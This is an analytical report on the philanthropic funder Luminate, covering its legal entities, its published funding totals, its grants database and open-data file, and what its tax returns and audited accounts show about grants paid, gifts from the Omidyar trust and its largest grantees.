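# Luminate's grants database, financial reporting and the size of its portfolio

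## Luminate's legal entities and the funding totals it publishes

Luminate is a philanthropic organisation founded in 2018 by Pam Omidyar and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. It funds work on digital rights, the accountability of technology companies and public-interest media through grants and sometimes through loans or equity stakes. It belongs to The Omidyar Group, a network of philanthropic organisations and firms associated with the Omidyars that also includes Omidyar Network, Democracy Fund and Humanity United.

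Luminate began as a team inside Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm founded in 2004. According to the timeline in LittleSis' *Luminate*, copied from Luminate's own history page, the firm made its first grant for government transparency in 2006, to the Sunlight Foundation in the United States. The firm started its Governance & Citizen Engagement initiative in 2010. In 2017 the initiative pledged $100 million to investigative journalism, independent media and related work, and in October 2018 it left Omidyar Network and took the name Luminate. In a sponsored interview, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Luminate* (2019), Stephen King, Luminate's chief executive at the time, said it left to defend the previous decade's gains against authoritarian governments and to fit its support more closely to the organisations it funded.

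The new organisation started with four programmes: civic empowerment, data and digital rights, financial transparency, and independent media. Technology has since become its main focus. Luminate's *About us*, in an unofficial copy from June 2026, lists the environmental impact of data centres, data privacy, a "healthy public square", the labour conditions of content moderators and data labellers, and competition in digital markets. Luminate funds groups in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, and organisations that serve the whole field.

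### The entities

Several legal entities share the Luminate name, and the law asks different things of each.

Luminate Foundation, Inc. is a private foundation in Washington, DC. US private foundations must file a public tax return each year, Form 990-PF, that lists every grant they paid. Impala's *Luminate Foundation Inc*, a page on a commercial grants database, lists $22.5 million in grants to 79 grantees for the filing year 2024. Luminate's open data also appears to belong to its US arm, because the IATI Registry, the index of funders that publish in the common format of the International Aid Transparency Initiative, lists Luminate at a Washington address with a US tax number.

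Luminate Projects Limited is a London company that dates from January 2020. Companies House's *Luminate Projects Limited* lists accounts for 2020 to 2023, and from 2021 on these are group accounts, which include the company's subsidiaries. It also names Pierre Omidyar and two other Americans as the people who control the company through a trust. For 2023, Endole's *Luminate Projects Limited*, a company-data page, shows a turnover of £24.45 million, up 63% on the year before, with only four employees. Assets of £11.55 million almost equal liabilities of £11.56 million, as one would expect of a company that passes money on and keeps very little. These sums may actually be in dollars, because the charity beneath this company keeps its books in dollars and Endole may have changed the currency sign without converting the amounts.

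That charity is Luminate Strategic Initiatives, registered in England and Wales since January 2024. Its trustees' report and audited accounts for 2024, *Luminate Strategic Initiatives*, put its income at $41,645. It spent $38,590, of which $36,363 paid for the audit, and made no grants, having awarded $33,525 in 2023. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Luminate Strategic Initiatives*, lists the 2024 income as £33,138. Impala's figure for Luminate Foundation is more than five hundred times larger, so anyone who searched only the British charity register would miss nearly all of Luminate's funding.

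The charity's papers give two different sources for this small sum. The trustees attribute it to Luminate Projects Limited, while a note to the accounts lists the donor as "PMO Trust". The initials match Pierre Morad Omidyar's. Both entries could be right if a family trust pays the parent company and the parent pays the charity, but the accounts do not show whether this is the case.

More work is also done under the charity's name than its accounts suggest. Luminate describes Luminate Strategic Initiatives as a team that works on policy, campaigns and litigation, mainly in Europe, and lists nine people who work for it or represent it. The accounts show no salaries; the trustees explain that Luminate Projects Limited and two service companies, Luminate UK Services Limited and Luminate US Services Limited, provide staff and offices under a framework agreement. Endole's *Luminate UK Services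 Limited* shows that the UK service company files its own accounts, though it handles running costs, not grants.

Luminate Holdings LLC is the least transparent of the entities. The charity's accounts list it as a related party but do not describe what it does. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a form of private company in the United States, and American law generally does not require such companies to publish accounts. It seems plausible that Luminate makes some of its investments through this entity, but none of these filings confirm it. Any such investments would not necessarily appear in the public registers.

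### Reset and outside money

Between 2020 and 2023 Luminate held some money from other funders. In 2020 Luminate and the Sandler Foundation, another American funder, launched Reset, an initiative against digital threats to democracy. Luminate said in its launch statement that it would run Reset itself, that the partnership would bring "greater funding", and that Reset would make grants and work on policy. Reset had no company of its own at first, and Policy Commons' *Reset* describes it as a programme of Luminate Projects Limited. King and Scott, the chief executives of Luminate and Reset, later named Omidyar Network, the Skoll Foundation and the Packard Foundation among Reset's other supporters. Reset became fully independent on 1 January 2024. A separate company, which appears in Endole's *Reset Tech UK Limited*, had been incorporated six months earlier.

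During those four years, Luminate Projects Limited could receive money from the Sandler Foundation as income and pay it out as a Reset grant, with no Omidyar money involved. Some of the company's 2023 turnover was presumably of this kind, but Endole's summary does not break turnover down by donor.

Luminate's funding total depends on whether it counts only what it gave to Reset from its own funds or everything that Reset spent. Its count of organisations supported likewise depends on whether it includes Reset's grantees. Luminate does not state which method its published figures use. Some grants also straddle the separation. Packard Foundation's *Reset Tech* lists one of $600,000 over 24 months from 2023, for a joint project on disinformation in the United States. Packard's second grant of $600,000, from 2025, clearly falls outside Luminate.

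### Committed, awarded and paid

One grant can produce three different figures for the same year, depending on whether the amount is committed, awarded or paid. *Committed* is the sum Luminate has promised to a recipient, often over several years, and the public grants database lists this amount. *Awarded* is the sum a Luminate entity books as a grant expense in the year the agreement takes effect, and the audited accounts report this amount. *Paid* is the cash that went to recipients during the year, regardless of when Luminate promised it, and Form 990-PF lists this amount.

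A grant to ARTICLE 19, a British free-expression organisation, shows how much the sum Luminate commits in a year can differ from the sum it pays out. The database lists the grant under 2024, with $1,156,000 committed to a 27-month project. If the agreement took effect in 2024, the entity that made the grant would normally record the whole sum in its accounts for that year. But Luminate's grant agreements can include a payment timetable, as its agreement with IDFI, a Georgian transparency group, does (Luminate, 2022). A 27-month project that starts in 2024 runs into 2026 at the earliest, so the payments could fall in three different tax years.

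Luminate Strategic Initiatives uses a different accounting rule, recording a grant when a payment falls due, so its awarded figure would be close to its paid figure. The charity made no grants in 2024, so this makes no practical difference yet, but it would if Luminate began to route substantial sums through the charity.

### The published totals

Luminate has published a headline funding total since its launch, usually in the last line of a standard paragraph about itself. Other organisations' copies of that paragraph preserve the older numbers. Giving Compass, an American guide for donors, still has the launch text. King repeated its figures in June 2019 in his foreword to Simply Secure's *On Trust & Transparency* (2019), a study of how grantees experienced the funding process. Later versions appear in *Luminate Group*, a profile on Devex, a news and jobs site for the aid sector, and on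 a funder page at The Conversation, a news site for academic writers. LittleSis, a database of influential people and organisations, has a copy of the 2020 "About us" page with another later version. The latest figures come from an unofficial June 2026 copy of Luminate's home page, *A better digital age is possible*.

| Date of the page | Funding | Organisations | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
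| Launch in 2018, repeated June 2019 | over $300m | over 200 | 18 | Giving Compass; Simply Secure |
| Undated, about 2019 | over $314m | 236 | 18 | Devex |
| 2020 | over $350m | 277 | 17 | LittleSis |
| Undated, in place by May 2024 | over $414m | 348 | 17 | The Conversation |
| June 2026 | $370m | 500+ since 2018, 252 of them current | not given | Luminate |

Because a running total cannot fall, Luminate must have changed what it counts at some point before June 2026. It most likely changed the starting date, so that the earlier totals include grants the team made at Omidyar Network and the $370 million does not. Luminate has not explained the drop, but the evidence for this inference is fairly good.

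Luminate's published funding totals evidently include money given before Luminate existed. King wrote in 2019 that the team had been part of Omidyar Network "for more than 10 years", and that "over that time" it had supported more than 200 organisations with more than $300 million. The ten years must start before the initiative's formal launch in 2010, probably with the first transparency grants in 2006. The next total, $314 million, is far too close to $300 million to be a new count, and Luminate presented it as the sum "to date". Luminate later used the same wording for the totals of $350 million and $414 million. Its list of past partners, *Alumni*, also covers this earlier period and includes the Sunlight Foundation, which received one of the 2006 grants.

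Luminate's 2026 home page counts "partners supported since 2018", so the starting date for the count of organisations has definitely changed. The $370 million figure appears beside that count, labelled "funding to the field", but has no date. It probably also starts in 2018, since it would be odd to put two figures with different starting dates side by side.

A later starting date also explains why the number of organisations rose while the money fell. A count of partners since 2018 includes an organisation that the team first funded in 2015 and still funded in 2019, but the funding total excludes the money it received before 2018. There were many such organisations. Simply Secure sent its survey to the 122 organisations in the portfolio in mid-2018, and most of them could have been included in the later count.

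Of the $414 million given in the text at The Conversation, $300 million dates from the Omidyar Network years, so Luminate had added only about $114 million when that text was written. It would have needed about $256 million more to reach $370 million by June 2026. If the text was up to date in May 2024, Luminate must have added well over $100 million a year since then, which is hard to believe beside the $22.5 million from Luminate Foundation. The text was probably already old. The total grew by $36 million between the Devex and LittleSis versions, roughly a year apart, and at that pace it would have passed $414 million in about 2022. Luminate would then have had four or five years to add the $256 million, at $50 million to $65 million a year. That is still a marked acceleration, which can be checked against the tax returns and audited accounts.

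Part of the gap may come from a change of measure. If the older totals counted money committed and the new one counts money paid, then grants the team promised before 2018 and paid afterwards would appear in both. The $100 million pledge of 2017 could account for much of this overlap. The $370 million might also include money that other funders gave to Reset.

Luminate may have dropped investments from its total, which would have the opposite effect. The launch total covered "grants and investments", but "funding to the field" could mean grants alone. If so, the grants since 2018 would have to be larger still to make up $370 million, and the acceleration would be steeper. Readers cannot check this in the database because Luminate withholds the amounts for companies, although it discloses one in a description, a convertible loan of $950,000 in 2018 to The Correspondent, a news venture.

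If the starting date did move to 2018, the two headline figures cover different periods and can be added together. The team's funding since the mid-2000s would then total about $670 million, less any grants that both figures count. Omidyar Network puts its own commitments at more than $1.94 billion, but adding that to the team's total would probably double-count the $300 million that the team gave out before it became Luminate.

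## What the public grants database records

Luminate launched a public database of its grants and investments in June 2019, according to King's foreword to the Simply Secure study. King described it as a record of current funding, but it now also lists many grants that ended long ago. Luminate dates one English version to 17 September 2024 and the Spanish version to 15 April 2025. Neither includes anything Luminate committed after spring 2025.

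### One entry, field by field

An entry consists of the recipient's name and nine fields. Luminate fills in all nine for a 2023 grant to Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation that works in several African countries.

| Field | Entry for Paradigm Initiative |
|---|---|
| Area of work | Participation & Dissent, Information Ecosystems |
| Geographic focus | Africa |
| Year | 2023 |
| Status | Current Partner |
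| Type | Non-Profit |
| Amount committed (US$) | 410,000 |
| Funding type | Grant: Foreign Public Charity Equivalent |
| Funding purpose | General Funding Grant |
| Description | Two-year grant for core operations and for programmes on digital rights and digital inclusion in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa |

The $410,000 is the total Luminate promised over two years, an average of $205,000 a year. The entry has no start month, end date or payment schedule, so a reader cannot work out how much Paradigm Initiative received in 2023. Only the description gives the two-year term and the three countries. The status field seems to describe the organisation's relationship with Luminate. If so, "Current Partner" does not show whether this grant is still running.

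The funding purpose gives the type of grant. Paradigm Initiative's is a "General Funding Grant", meaning general support that it can spend on salaries, rent or any of its programmes. Other entries list a "Project Grant", "Program Grant" or "One-Off Funding Grant".

The funding type comes from US tax law. "Foreign Public Charity Equivalent" means that Luminate has determined that Paradigm Initiative, a non-US organisation, is equivalent to a US public charity, which simplifies the grant. Some other entries are marked "Expenditure Responsibility", which requires a US foundation to collect reports on how the recipient spent the money. Only a US foundation needs either category, so these entries almost certainly record grants from Luminate Foundation.

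Other entries have no US tax category. Luminate lists $102,000 for Perludem, which is building a coalition against election disinformation in Indonesia. The entry is labelled "Project Agreement" in both the type and the purpose field. The ARTICLE 19 grant has the same label. These agreements may come from a different entity, perhaps Luminate Projects Limited, but no field identifies the payer. Anyone matching the database to the tax returns therefore has to guess which entries to look for.

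The database has no field for results or for the reasons behind a grant, though the descriptions occasionally include a reason. In the description of a three-year grant to Superrr Lab, Luminate writes that "LSI", evidently Luminate Strategic Initiatives, values the lab's work to open the debate about technology to the people it affects most. The mention of LSI is odd because the charity has awarded so little. Its staff probably chose the grant and another entity paid for it.

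Most descriptions are less helpful, and their quality varies a lot. The description for BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, covers its membership and role but not what the money is for. The one for Data Privacy Brazil refers to a "proposed" agreement of $500,000, which suggests that someone copied the description from an internal funding proposal.

The database also has no identification numbers for recipients, so similar names are easy to confuse. For example, Luminate funds both Paradigm Initiative and Paradigm Leadership Support Initiative, a separate Nigerian group that involves citizens in public audits.

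Some of the missing dates are available from Transparency Initiative, a site where several funders pooled their grant records until 2021. It lists start and end dates for Luminate's grants. For example, a $230,000 core grant to Abraji, a Brazilian association of investigative journalists, ran from September 2021 to May 2022. These dates also need checking, because the site gives July 2005 as the start of a $570,000 grant to the Ukrainian group 2030 Tech for Public Good, which is before the team had made its first grant.

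### Why the entries do not add up to a total

The database's entries go back well before 2018, so adding them all up would not give Luminate's funding since that year. Luminate lists support for a two-day event in 2014 on the open internet and open government in Poland and its region, and a project that Omidyar Network ran with MIT to test theories about government transparency.

A reader can use the year field to exclude older grants, but the remaining sum would still have gaps. Luminate withholds the amounts it invests in for-profit companies, so those investments would count as zero. Dividing the sum by organisation is harder. For example, one 2024 grant to the Association for Progressive Communications funds both a network of groups in Asia and the creation of a separate organisation, What to Fix. Luminate also contributes to the NetGain Partnership, a collaboration between several funders,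 and the entry does not show who eventually received the money.

### Programmes

Luminate has organised its work in at least four ways. At Omidyar Network the team's areas were civic tech, data governance, fiscal governance and independent media, and Simply Secure's charts still use those names. Luminate's first four programmes match these areas closely enough that a reader can follow each one across 2018.

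The next change was bigger. Luminate Foundation's tax return for 2022 has only two programmes:

- **Information Ecosystems** covers investigative journalism, misinformation, freedom of expression and the accountability of digital platforms. The foundation attributes $17,827,031 to it.
- **Participation & Dissent** covers work to make civic and political life more inclusive and to protect people who challenge power. The foundation attributes $16,495,900 to it.

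That is a split of 52% to 48%. The two sums add up to the $34,322,931 that the foundation paid in grants that year, so it must have assigned every dollar to one programme or the other. In the database, however, Paradigm Initiative's $410,000 grant has both labels, with no division of the money between them, and so does Perludem's. Anyone who totalled the database by programme would count such grants twice and could not reproduce the split on the tax return. The return also leaves out whatever Luminate's other entities paid.

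Independent media fits easily within Information Ecosystems, and most of the civic empowerment work presumably moved to Participation & Dissent. Financial transparency has no obvious successor. In 2022 the foundation still paid the Tax Justice Network, Finance Uncovered and Publish What You Pay, which all work on tax, illicit finance or payments by extractive companies. Its return does not show which programme each payment belongs to, so a reader would have to classify the grants one by one to find out whether Luminate has cut its spending on these subjects since 2018.

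By June 2026 the programmes were mostly regional. Luminate's home page describes one each for Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, and a global one that supports the field. The African programme concentrates on countries with large technology start-up markets, such as Nigeria and Kenya. The European one works through regulators, courts and storytellers, and the Latin American one connects digital rights with democracy, climate and labour. A grant for digital rights in Nigeria would once have come under data and digital rights, later under one or both of the two broad programmes, and would now come under Africa. Converting totals from one set of programmes to another requires going back to the individual grants.

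### Regions

The geographic focus field is better for comparing years, because "Africa" means the same thing even if Luminate changes its programmes. But the database gives no subtotals by region, and no reliable regional split of the money is available. The Spanish version appears to offer a download in return for an email address, so a reader could calculate regional totals from that.

Luminate Foundation's 2022 tax return lists recipients' addresses, which allows a rough count by region. The foundation paid about 130 organisations that year. About 50 had addresses in the United States, 43 in Europe (including Ukraine and Georgia), 24 in Africa, 13 in Latin America, and two in Asia and the Pacific.

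These numbers overstate the American share of the work. Avina Americas has a Washington address but used its grant for digital rights in Latin America. The East West Management Institute, in New York, received money for freedom of expression in Asia, particularly Malaysia. The Media Development Investment Fund, also in New York, received a grant for a technical assistance programme in Southeast Asia. Asia's real share must therefore have been well above two recipients in 130, though probably still the smallest of any region.

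Even so, much of the American funding did stay in the United States. The 2022 recipients include United We Dream, UndocuBlack and Just Futures Law, which all work on immigrants' rights there. None of the five programmes on the 2026 home page covers the United States, and such domestic work would not fit easily into the global programme. Luminate has probably wound much of it down, so the regional mix in 2022 would be a poor guide to the current one.

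### Grants for work on AI

The database has no label for AI, so readers have to search the names and descriptions. The clearest example of an AI grantee is Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016 that develops good practice for AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Partnership on AI*, a page in a directory of civic technology projects, lists two grants from Luminate, in 2018 and 2020. Luminate Foundation made another payment in 2022 and had approved more for later years.

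Luminate also funds the AI accountability network of the Pulitzer Center, a US non-profit that supports journalism. The network pays reporters, especially local ones, to investigate how governments and others fund, build and deploy AI systems. Luminate's grant covers a strategy for linking that reporting with audience engagement. Luminate's 2024 grants include one to Data Privacy Brazil, for strategies on AI governance, and one to Citizen by Zikoko, a Nigerian media project that helps people follow decisions about AI and digital rights.

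Some AI grants are hard to find because the money goes to a parent or host organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, belongs to the Nuffield Foundation, so its grants appear on the tax return under Nuffield's name. Similarly, the 2022 return lists support for an "AI Now" project under Aspiration, a non-profit in San Francisco.

The Nuffield grants come under the expenditure responsibility rule, so the tax return includes much of what the database leaves out. Luminate Foundation made the first grant on 8 October 2020 and the second on 1 July 2022. By the 2022 return, Nuffield had spent all of the first and $45,500 of the second. The return also lists the dates of Nuffield's reports and records that Nuffield did not divert any money to other uses. The 2024 return, reproduced by the data aggregator Siviq, gives the same purpose, data and AI that "work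 for people and society", so the second grant was presumably still under way.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work* confirms the amount of Luminate's grant to the fund. It says the fund will use the money to support more organisations, build their skills and give a stronger voice to the communities most at risk from AI. The announcement is undated, but it describes the EU as beginning a new political cycle, which suggests 2024. It quotes the policy director of Luminate Strategic Initiatives, but that charity made no grants in 2024, so the money most likely came from another Luminate entity.

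The fund passes its money on to other organisations, so Luminate's records will not show who finally receives the $1 million. Philea (2020), an association of European foundations, reported that the Network of European Foundations hosted the fund when it started in 2020 with Luminate among its seven supporters. If that arrangement continued, Luminate may have recorded the grant under the host's name rather than the fund's. The fund later announced in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* (European AI & Society Fund) that within 18 months it had raised ten times its 2020 opening call of €1 million.

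Luminate's share of one joint grant is unclear. Silicon Republic's *An expert group to keep AI accountable launched at Trinity* (2024) reports that the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin received nearly €1.5 million from Luminate, the MacArthur Foundation and the AI Collaborative, another Omidyar Group initiative. MacArthur Foundation's *Trinity College Dublin* puts MacArthur's share at $400,000 over four years, which leaves roughly €1.1 million from the two Omidyar organisations together.

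| Recipient | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2018 | $1,000,000 | Civic Tech Field Guide |
| Partnership on AI | 2020 | $500,000 | Civic Tech Field Guide |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2020 | $260,000 | Luminate |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2022 | $158,000 | Luminate |
| Data Privacy Brazil | 2024 | $500,000 | Luminate |
| European AI & Society Fund | about 2024 | $1,000,000 | European AI & Society Fund |

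These six grants total about $3.4 million, just under 1% of the $370 million that Luminate reports in funding to the field. The true share is surely higher, because the table leaves out the Pulitzer Center, the Dublin lab and AI Now, and many digital rights groups spend part of their general support grants on AI. For example, Luminate's description of its grant to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, mentions AI policy alongside surveillance and disinformation. There is no sound way to decide how much of such a grant to count as AI funding.

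### The open-data file

Luminate also publishes grant data in the IATI format, which software can read and combine with other funders' data. IATI's *Reporting Org* page for Luminate shows 271 activities in a single file, with each activity usually corresponding to one grant. The file's Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence allows anyone to reuse the data if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms.

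Luminate Foundation is the publisher and the only funder in the file, so other entities' grants are probably absent. Every activity has a region, but only 42 of the 271, about 15%, have a country. A region may be enough for a grant like Paradigm Initiative's, which covers three countries, but without a country for most of the others, readers can't use the file to work out how much Luminate gives in, say, Kenya or Brazil.

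The file contains 1,015 transactions, each with a date and a value. They seem to include individual payments as well as the original commitments, because there are nearly four for each activity. If so, the file has the payment dates that the database lacks. It contains no results and no budgets for future years. Only 46 of the transactions have an identification code for the recipient, and only 24 of those codes are valid, so a reader would have to match nearly all recipients to other records by name.

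Luminate states in its IATI registry entry that it has told all grantees about the publication, leaves out personal names, and may remove or anonymise information where a grant carries security risks. This is a reasonable precaution for groups that investigate corruption or defend LGBT people in hostile countries, but it means that nobody outside Luminate knows how many grants it has altered. All 271 activities have some text in the recipient field, but that text could be a placeholder. The protection is limited for grants from Luminate Foundation, which has to list its recipients on a public tax return.

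According to the registry entry, the file should be updated every six months, but neither the entry nor the IATI summary gives the date of the last update. The file may be old. The registry entry still describes the four programmes of 2018, which Luminate had dropped by the time of its 2022 tax return, and refers readers to a data policy on Omidyar Network's website. The file also looks small for a complete record, given that Luminate Foundation paid about 130 organisations in 2022 alone. None of this is conclusive, because Luminate could have added new grants without rewriting the description. The date of the latest transaction in the file would show how recent the data are.

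## What tax returns and audited accounts show

Luminate Foundation's tax returns and audited accounts show how much money the foundation sent out in a given year, which the database and the open-data file cannot show for Luminate. The returns and accounts leave out Luminate's other entities.

### Grants awarded and paid

| Year | Awarded | Paid | Number of grants paid | Still owed at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
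| 2020 | $62.1m | $49.0m | 132 | $22.2m |
| 2021 | $39.8m | $38.8m | 247 | $19.6m |
| 2022 | $35.0m | $34.3m | 153 | $20.3m |
| 2023 | $19.6m | $28.5m | 126 | $11.4m |
| 2024 | about $16.0m | $22.5m | 91 | about $4.9m |

Most of these figures come from the returns and accounts. The 2021 payments come from Granted AI, a commercial grants database. The 2024 payments and all the grant counts come from *Luminate Foundation Inc* in another such database, Grantable. Grantable also lists the foundation's 2024 expenses as $16.04 million. In earlier years, nearly all the expenses on the return were grants awarded, so this is a good estimate of the 2024 awards.

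The 2024 payments fit the balance sheet. The foundation started the year with $32.67 million in assets and earned $0.87 million. After paying out $22.50 million, it should have had $11.04 million left, and Grantable lists $11.03 million.

Luminate Foundation existed in 2018 and 2019 but probably paid out very little. A US foundation that gives more than the legal minimum can carry the excess forward, and Luminate Foundation's 2023 return lists no excess from either year. The foundation also owed no grants when 2020 began. Until the end of 2019, the team's grants seem to have come from Omidyar Network Fund, the older Omidyar foundation. According to Luminate Foundation's *Financial Statements December 31, 2021 and 2020*, it took on $9.3 million of that fund's unpaid grants on 1 January 2020, along with $20.9 million in further commitments.

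No 2025 figure is available yet. With the usual extension, the return for that year fell due only in November 2026.

The 2023 figures show how awards and payments fit together. Luminate Foundation's *Financial Statements December 31, 2023 and 2022* put the awards for 2023 at $19,616,126. Over the same year, the amount the foundation owed to grantees fell from $20,250,057 to $11,354,672, a drop of $8,895,385. It must therefore have paid for that drop as well as for the new awards:

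$19,616,126 + $8,895,385 = $28,511,511

This matches the payments on the tax return to the dollar. Of the money the foundation paid in 2023, $12.8 million went to grants awarded that year. The other $15.7 million, more than half the total, went to grants promised in earlier years.

The same calculation does not match the tax return for 2021. The accounts imply that the foundation paid out $42.3 million that year, about $3.5 million more than the payments figure on the return. This may be because the return's payments column generally leaves out grants to organisations that the foundation or its donors control, since these don't normally count towards the legal minimum. If so, some of the difference may have gone to another Omidyar entity.

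### The gap between the payments and the published $370 million

From 2020 to 2024 the foundation paid about $173 million, which is $197 million short of the $370 million on Luminate's home page. Several things could fill the gap:

- Omidyar Network Fund's grants for the team in 2018 and 2019 would count if the published total starts in 2018. The older running total rose by about $50 million between the launch and the 2020 version, and grants from earlier in 2018 would come on top. A rough guess for the two years is $60 million to $100 million.
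- Luminate Foundation has presumably made more payments since 2024. It could pay at most $11 million without new gifts. At the 2024 rate, it would have paid about $34 million by June 2026.
- Other entities make grants too. Luminate Projects Limited had a turnover of £24.45 million in 2023 and, judging by the growth rate, about £15 million in 2022. Some of this paid for staff or came from Reset's outside funders.
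- Luminate may count investments. The foundation bought about $4 million of these in 2020, and other entities may hold more.
- Luminate may count promises it has not yet paid. The foundation owed about $4.9 million at the end of 2024, though this overlaps with the later payments.

These items bring the total to between $250 million and $310 million without the other entities. To reach $370 million, the other entities would have had to give $60 million to $120 million. That is three to six years of Luminate Projects Limited's turnover at its 2022 and 2023 average, even if the sums are in dollars and all of it went on grants. So $370 million is plausible, but a large part of it would have to come from entities that do not publish a yearly list of grants paid.

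The foundation's payments fell every year and were 54% lower in 2024 than in 2020, so the returns do not show the acceleration that the published totals seemed to imply. If Luminate's overall funding grew after 2022, the growth happened elsewhere in the group. The number of recipients also suggests funding from elsewhere in the group. The foundation paid 79 organisations in 2024, while Luminate counted 252 current partners in June 2026, although some of those partners may have been between payments.

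Adding the entities' figures together could count transfers between them twice. Luminate Strategic Initiatives, for example, lists both Luminate Projects Limited and Luminate Foundation among its possible funders. So far the charity's income has been too small for this to matter.

### Gifts from the Omidyar trust

The Pierre M. Omidyar Trust, probably the "PMO Trust" in the British charity's accounts, gives Luminate Foundation shares, which the foundation sells. The trust earmarks each gift for the following year's operations. The foundation has no endowment that could support its grants indefinitely.

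| Year | Gifts from the trust | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $52.8m | $57.9m |
| 2021 | $44.5m | $59.8m |
| 2022 | $35.2m | $59.7m |
| 2023 | none | $32.7m |
| 2024 | apparently none | $11.0m |

Luminate Foundation's 2020 tax return lists $55.7 million from sales of shares that had originally cost $9. These may have been eBay shares that Omidyar had held since he founded the company.

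Until 2022 each gift roughly replaced what the foundation spent that year, so its assets stayed close to $60 million. The foundation received no gift in 2023 and paid that year's grants from its reserves. The same probably happened in 2024, because Grantable lists revenue of $874,305, all of it net investment income.

At the end of 2024 the foundation had $11.0 million, or about $6.1 million after subtracting the grants it owed. Even the full $11.0 million would have covered only about six months of payments at the 2024 rate, so the foundation needed new money to keep giving at that rate through 2025.

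The fall in the foundation's assets does not show that Luminate is closing or that its total budget has shrunk as fast. The trust could resume its gifts at any time or fund another entity instead. Luminate Projects Limited's turnover rose by 63% in 2023, the year the gifts to the foundation stopped, which is consistent with a shift of money to Britain. But 2023 was also Reset's last year inside Luminate, so Reset could account for some or all of the increase.

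US tax law is also little help in predicting the future budget. It requires a private foundation to distribute roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, which for Luminate Foundation came to $2.2 million in 2023. The foundation paid thirteen times as much. From 2020 to 2023 it paid $145 million more than required, and it can count that excess toward the minimum for up to five years after each payment. It could therefore stop making grants for a while without breaking the rule.

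The foundation awards grants before it pays them, so awards are a better indication of its future spending than payments are. Awards fell by about three quarters between 2020 and 2024. At the end of 2023 the foundation owed only $1.8 million in grant payments due in 2025, so nearly all of its 2025 grant budget depended on decisions it had not yet made.

### Staff and other costs

Luminate Foundation has no paid staff. Related companies provide staff and services free of charge, and the accounts record the estimated value of these as both income and expense. In 2023 the total was $11,384,103, of which $11,027,003 came from Luminate Holdings LLC and the rest from ON Affiliates LLC, another Omidyar company. So Luminate Holdings, whose role was unclear from the British filings, provides most of the American foundation's staff and services.

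Luminate Foundation's *Financial Statements December 31, 2022 and 2021* break these costs down further. In 2022 the foundation recorded $5.5 million for salaries and benefits, $4.5 million for consultants and other professional fees, and $3.0 million for other operating costs. It classed about two thirds of the total as the cost of grantmaking work, such as reviewing proposals and monitoring grants, and the rest as management.

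| Year | Donated services | Total expenses | Grants awarded as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10.6m | $73.4m | 85% |
| 2021 | $12.7m | $53.1m | 75% |
| 2022 | $12.9m | $49.1m | 71% |
| 2023 | $11.4m | $31.0m | 63% |

The falling share overstates the decline, because awards dropped sharply in 2023 while staff were still managing grants from earlier years. If grants are counted when paid rather than when awarded, they made up about 71% of payments and donated services combined in 2023, down from 82% in 2020. The share still fell because the foundation's grantmaking shrank much faster than its support costs.

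The tax return leaves out donated services. Grants make up 99.8% of expenses on the 2023 return, so anyone who read only the return would conclude that Luminate Foundation costs almost nothing to run.

### The largest grantees

For 2023, Granted AI lists the biggest grants in order, and the amounts agree with the tax return. For 2024, Grantable and Kindora's *Luminate Foundation Inc*, another automated profile, list the same grants at the top. But these lists rank individual grants. The East West Management Institute received two in each year, which together made it the second-largest recipient in 2023 and the largest in 2024.

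| Largest recipients in 2023 | Paid | Largest recipients in 2024 | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | $1,000,000 | East West Management Institute | $1,063,173 |
| East West Management Institute | $877,610 | Amalgamated Charitable Foundation | $1,000,000 |
| Conectas | $784,000 | Data & Society | $650,000 |
| Correctiv | $710,000 | R3D | $650,000 |
| More in Common | $700,000 | Washington Office on Latin America | $600,000 |
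| Data & Society; Open Government Partnership | $650,000 each | Tifa Foundation | $550,000 |

Most of the 2023 recipients spend the money on their own work. They include Liberty, a British civil liberties group; Conectas, a Brazilian human rights organisation; Correctiv, a German investigative newsroom; and Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology.

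Intermediaries, which pass on at least part of their money, are more prominent in 2024. The Amalgamated Charitable Foundation received $1 million to fund Black feminist movements around the world, so other groups presumably received most of it. The larger of the East West Management Institute's grants supports a "cluster" of work on freedom of expression, which probably involves several local organisations. Tifa, an Indonesian foundation, and the Inter-American Foundation, a US government agency that received $500,000, also make their own grants. These four recipients account for $3.1 million, or 14% of everything Luminate Foundation paid that year. R3D, a Mexican digital rights group, and CalMatters, a Californian newsroom that received $500,000 for a consortium on AI reporting, do the work themselves.

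Impala lists Data & Society as the largest recipient over the longer term, with $4.9 million, followed by Avina Americas with $4.0 million and NEO Philanthropy with $3.8 million. Avina and NEO are both largely intermediaries. NEO, for example, runs pooled funds and hosts other groups' projects. These totals are less reliable than the yearly figures because Impala does not give the period they cover, and they may include grants that the foundation had approved but not yet paid.

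No single grantee dominates. Liberty's $1 million was 3.5% of the 2023 payments. Of the 749 grants that Grantable counts from 2020 to 2024, 16 were for $1 million or more, and the most common size was between $100,000 and $250,000.

### Grants and investments

Luminate's database lists grants, project agreements and investments in companies, but it gives no amounts for the companies, so readers cannot tell how the money is divided between grants and investments. Luminate did disclose the $950,000 for The Correspondent, which was a convertible loan, a loan that can be converted into shares in the borrower.

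The audited accounts show that Luminate Foundation bought $3,995,093 of investments from Omidyar Network Fund when it took over the team's grants in January 2020. These were programme-related investments, which a foundation makes mainly for charitable reasons, and mission-related investments, which fit its mission but usually aim for a financial return too. The accounts do not give separate figures for the two types. The foundation bought nothing further from 2021 to 2023.

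This small portfolio lost most of its value in 2020, when the foundation recorded an investment loss of $2,279,605, which left $1,715,488. The accounts do not list the investments behind that loss. The loan to The Correspondent may have been one of them, since the publication closed at the end of that year.

The remaining investments were $1 million in private notes, a form of loan, and a $715,488 stake in CcHUB Growth Capital, a Nigerian investment fund. In 2021 CcHUB failed to provide reliable financial information or audited accounts, so Luminate Foundation could no longer calculate the fund's value from the fund's books. The foundation valued its stake at cost, which it considered the best available estimate. A year later it no longer had the stake and recorded a loss of $715,489.

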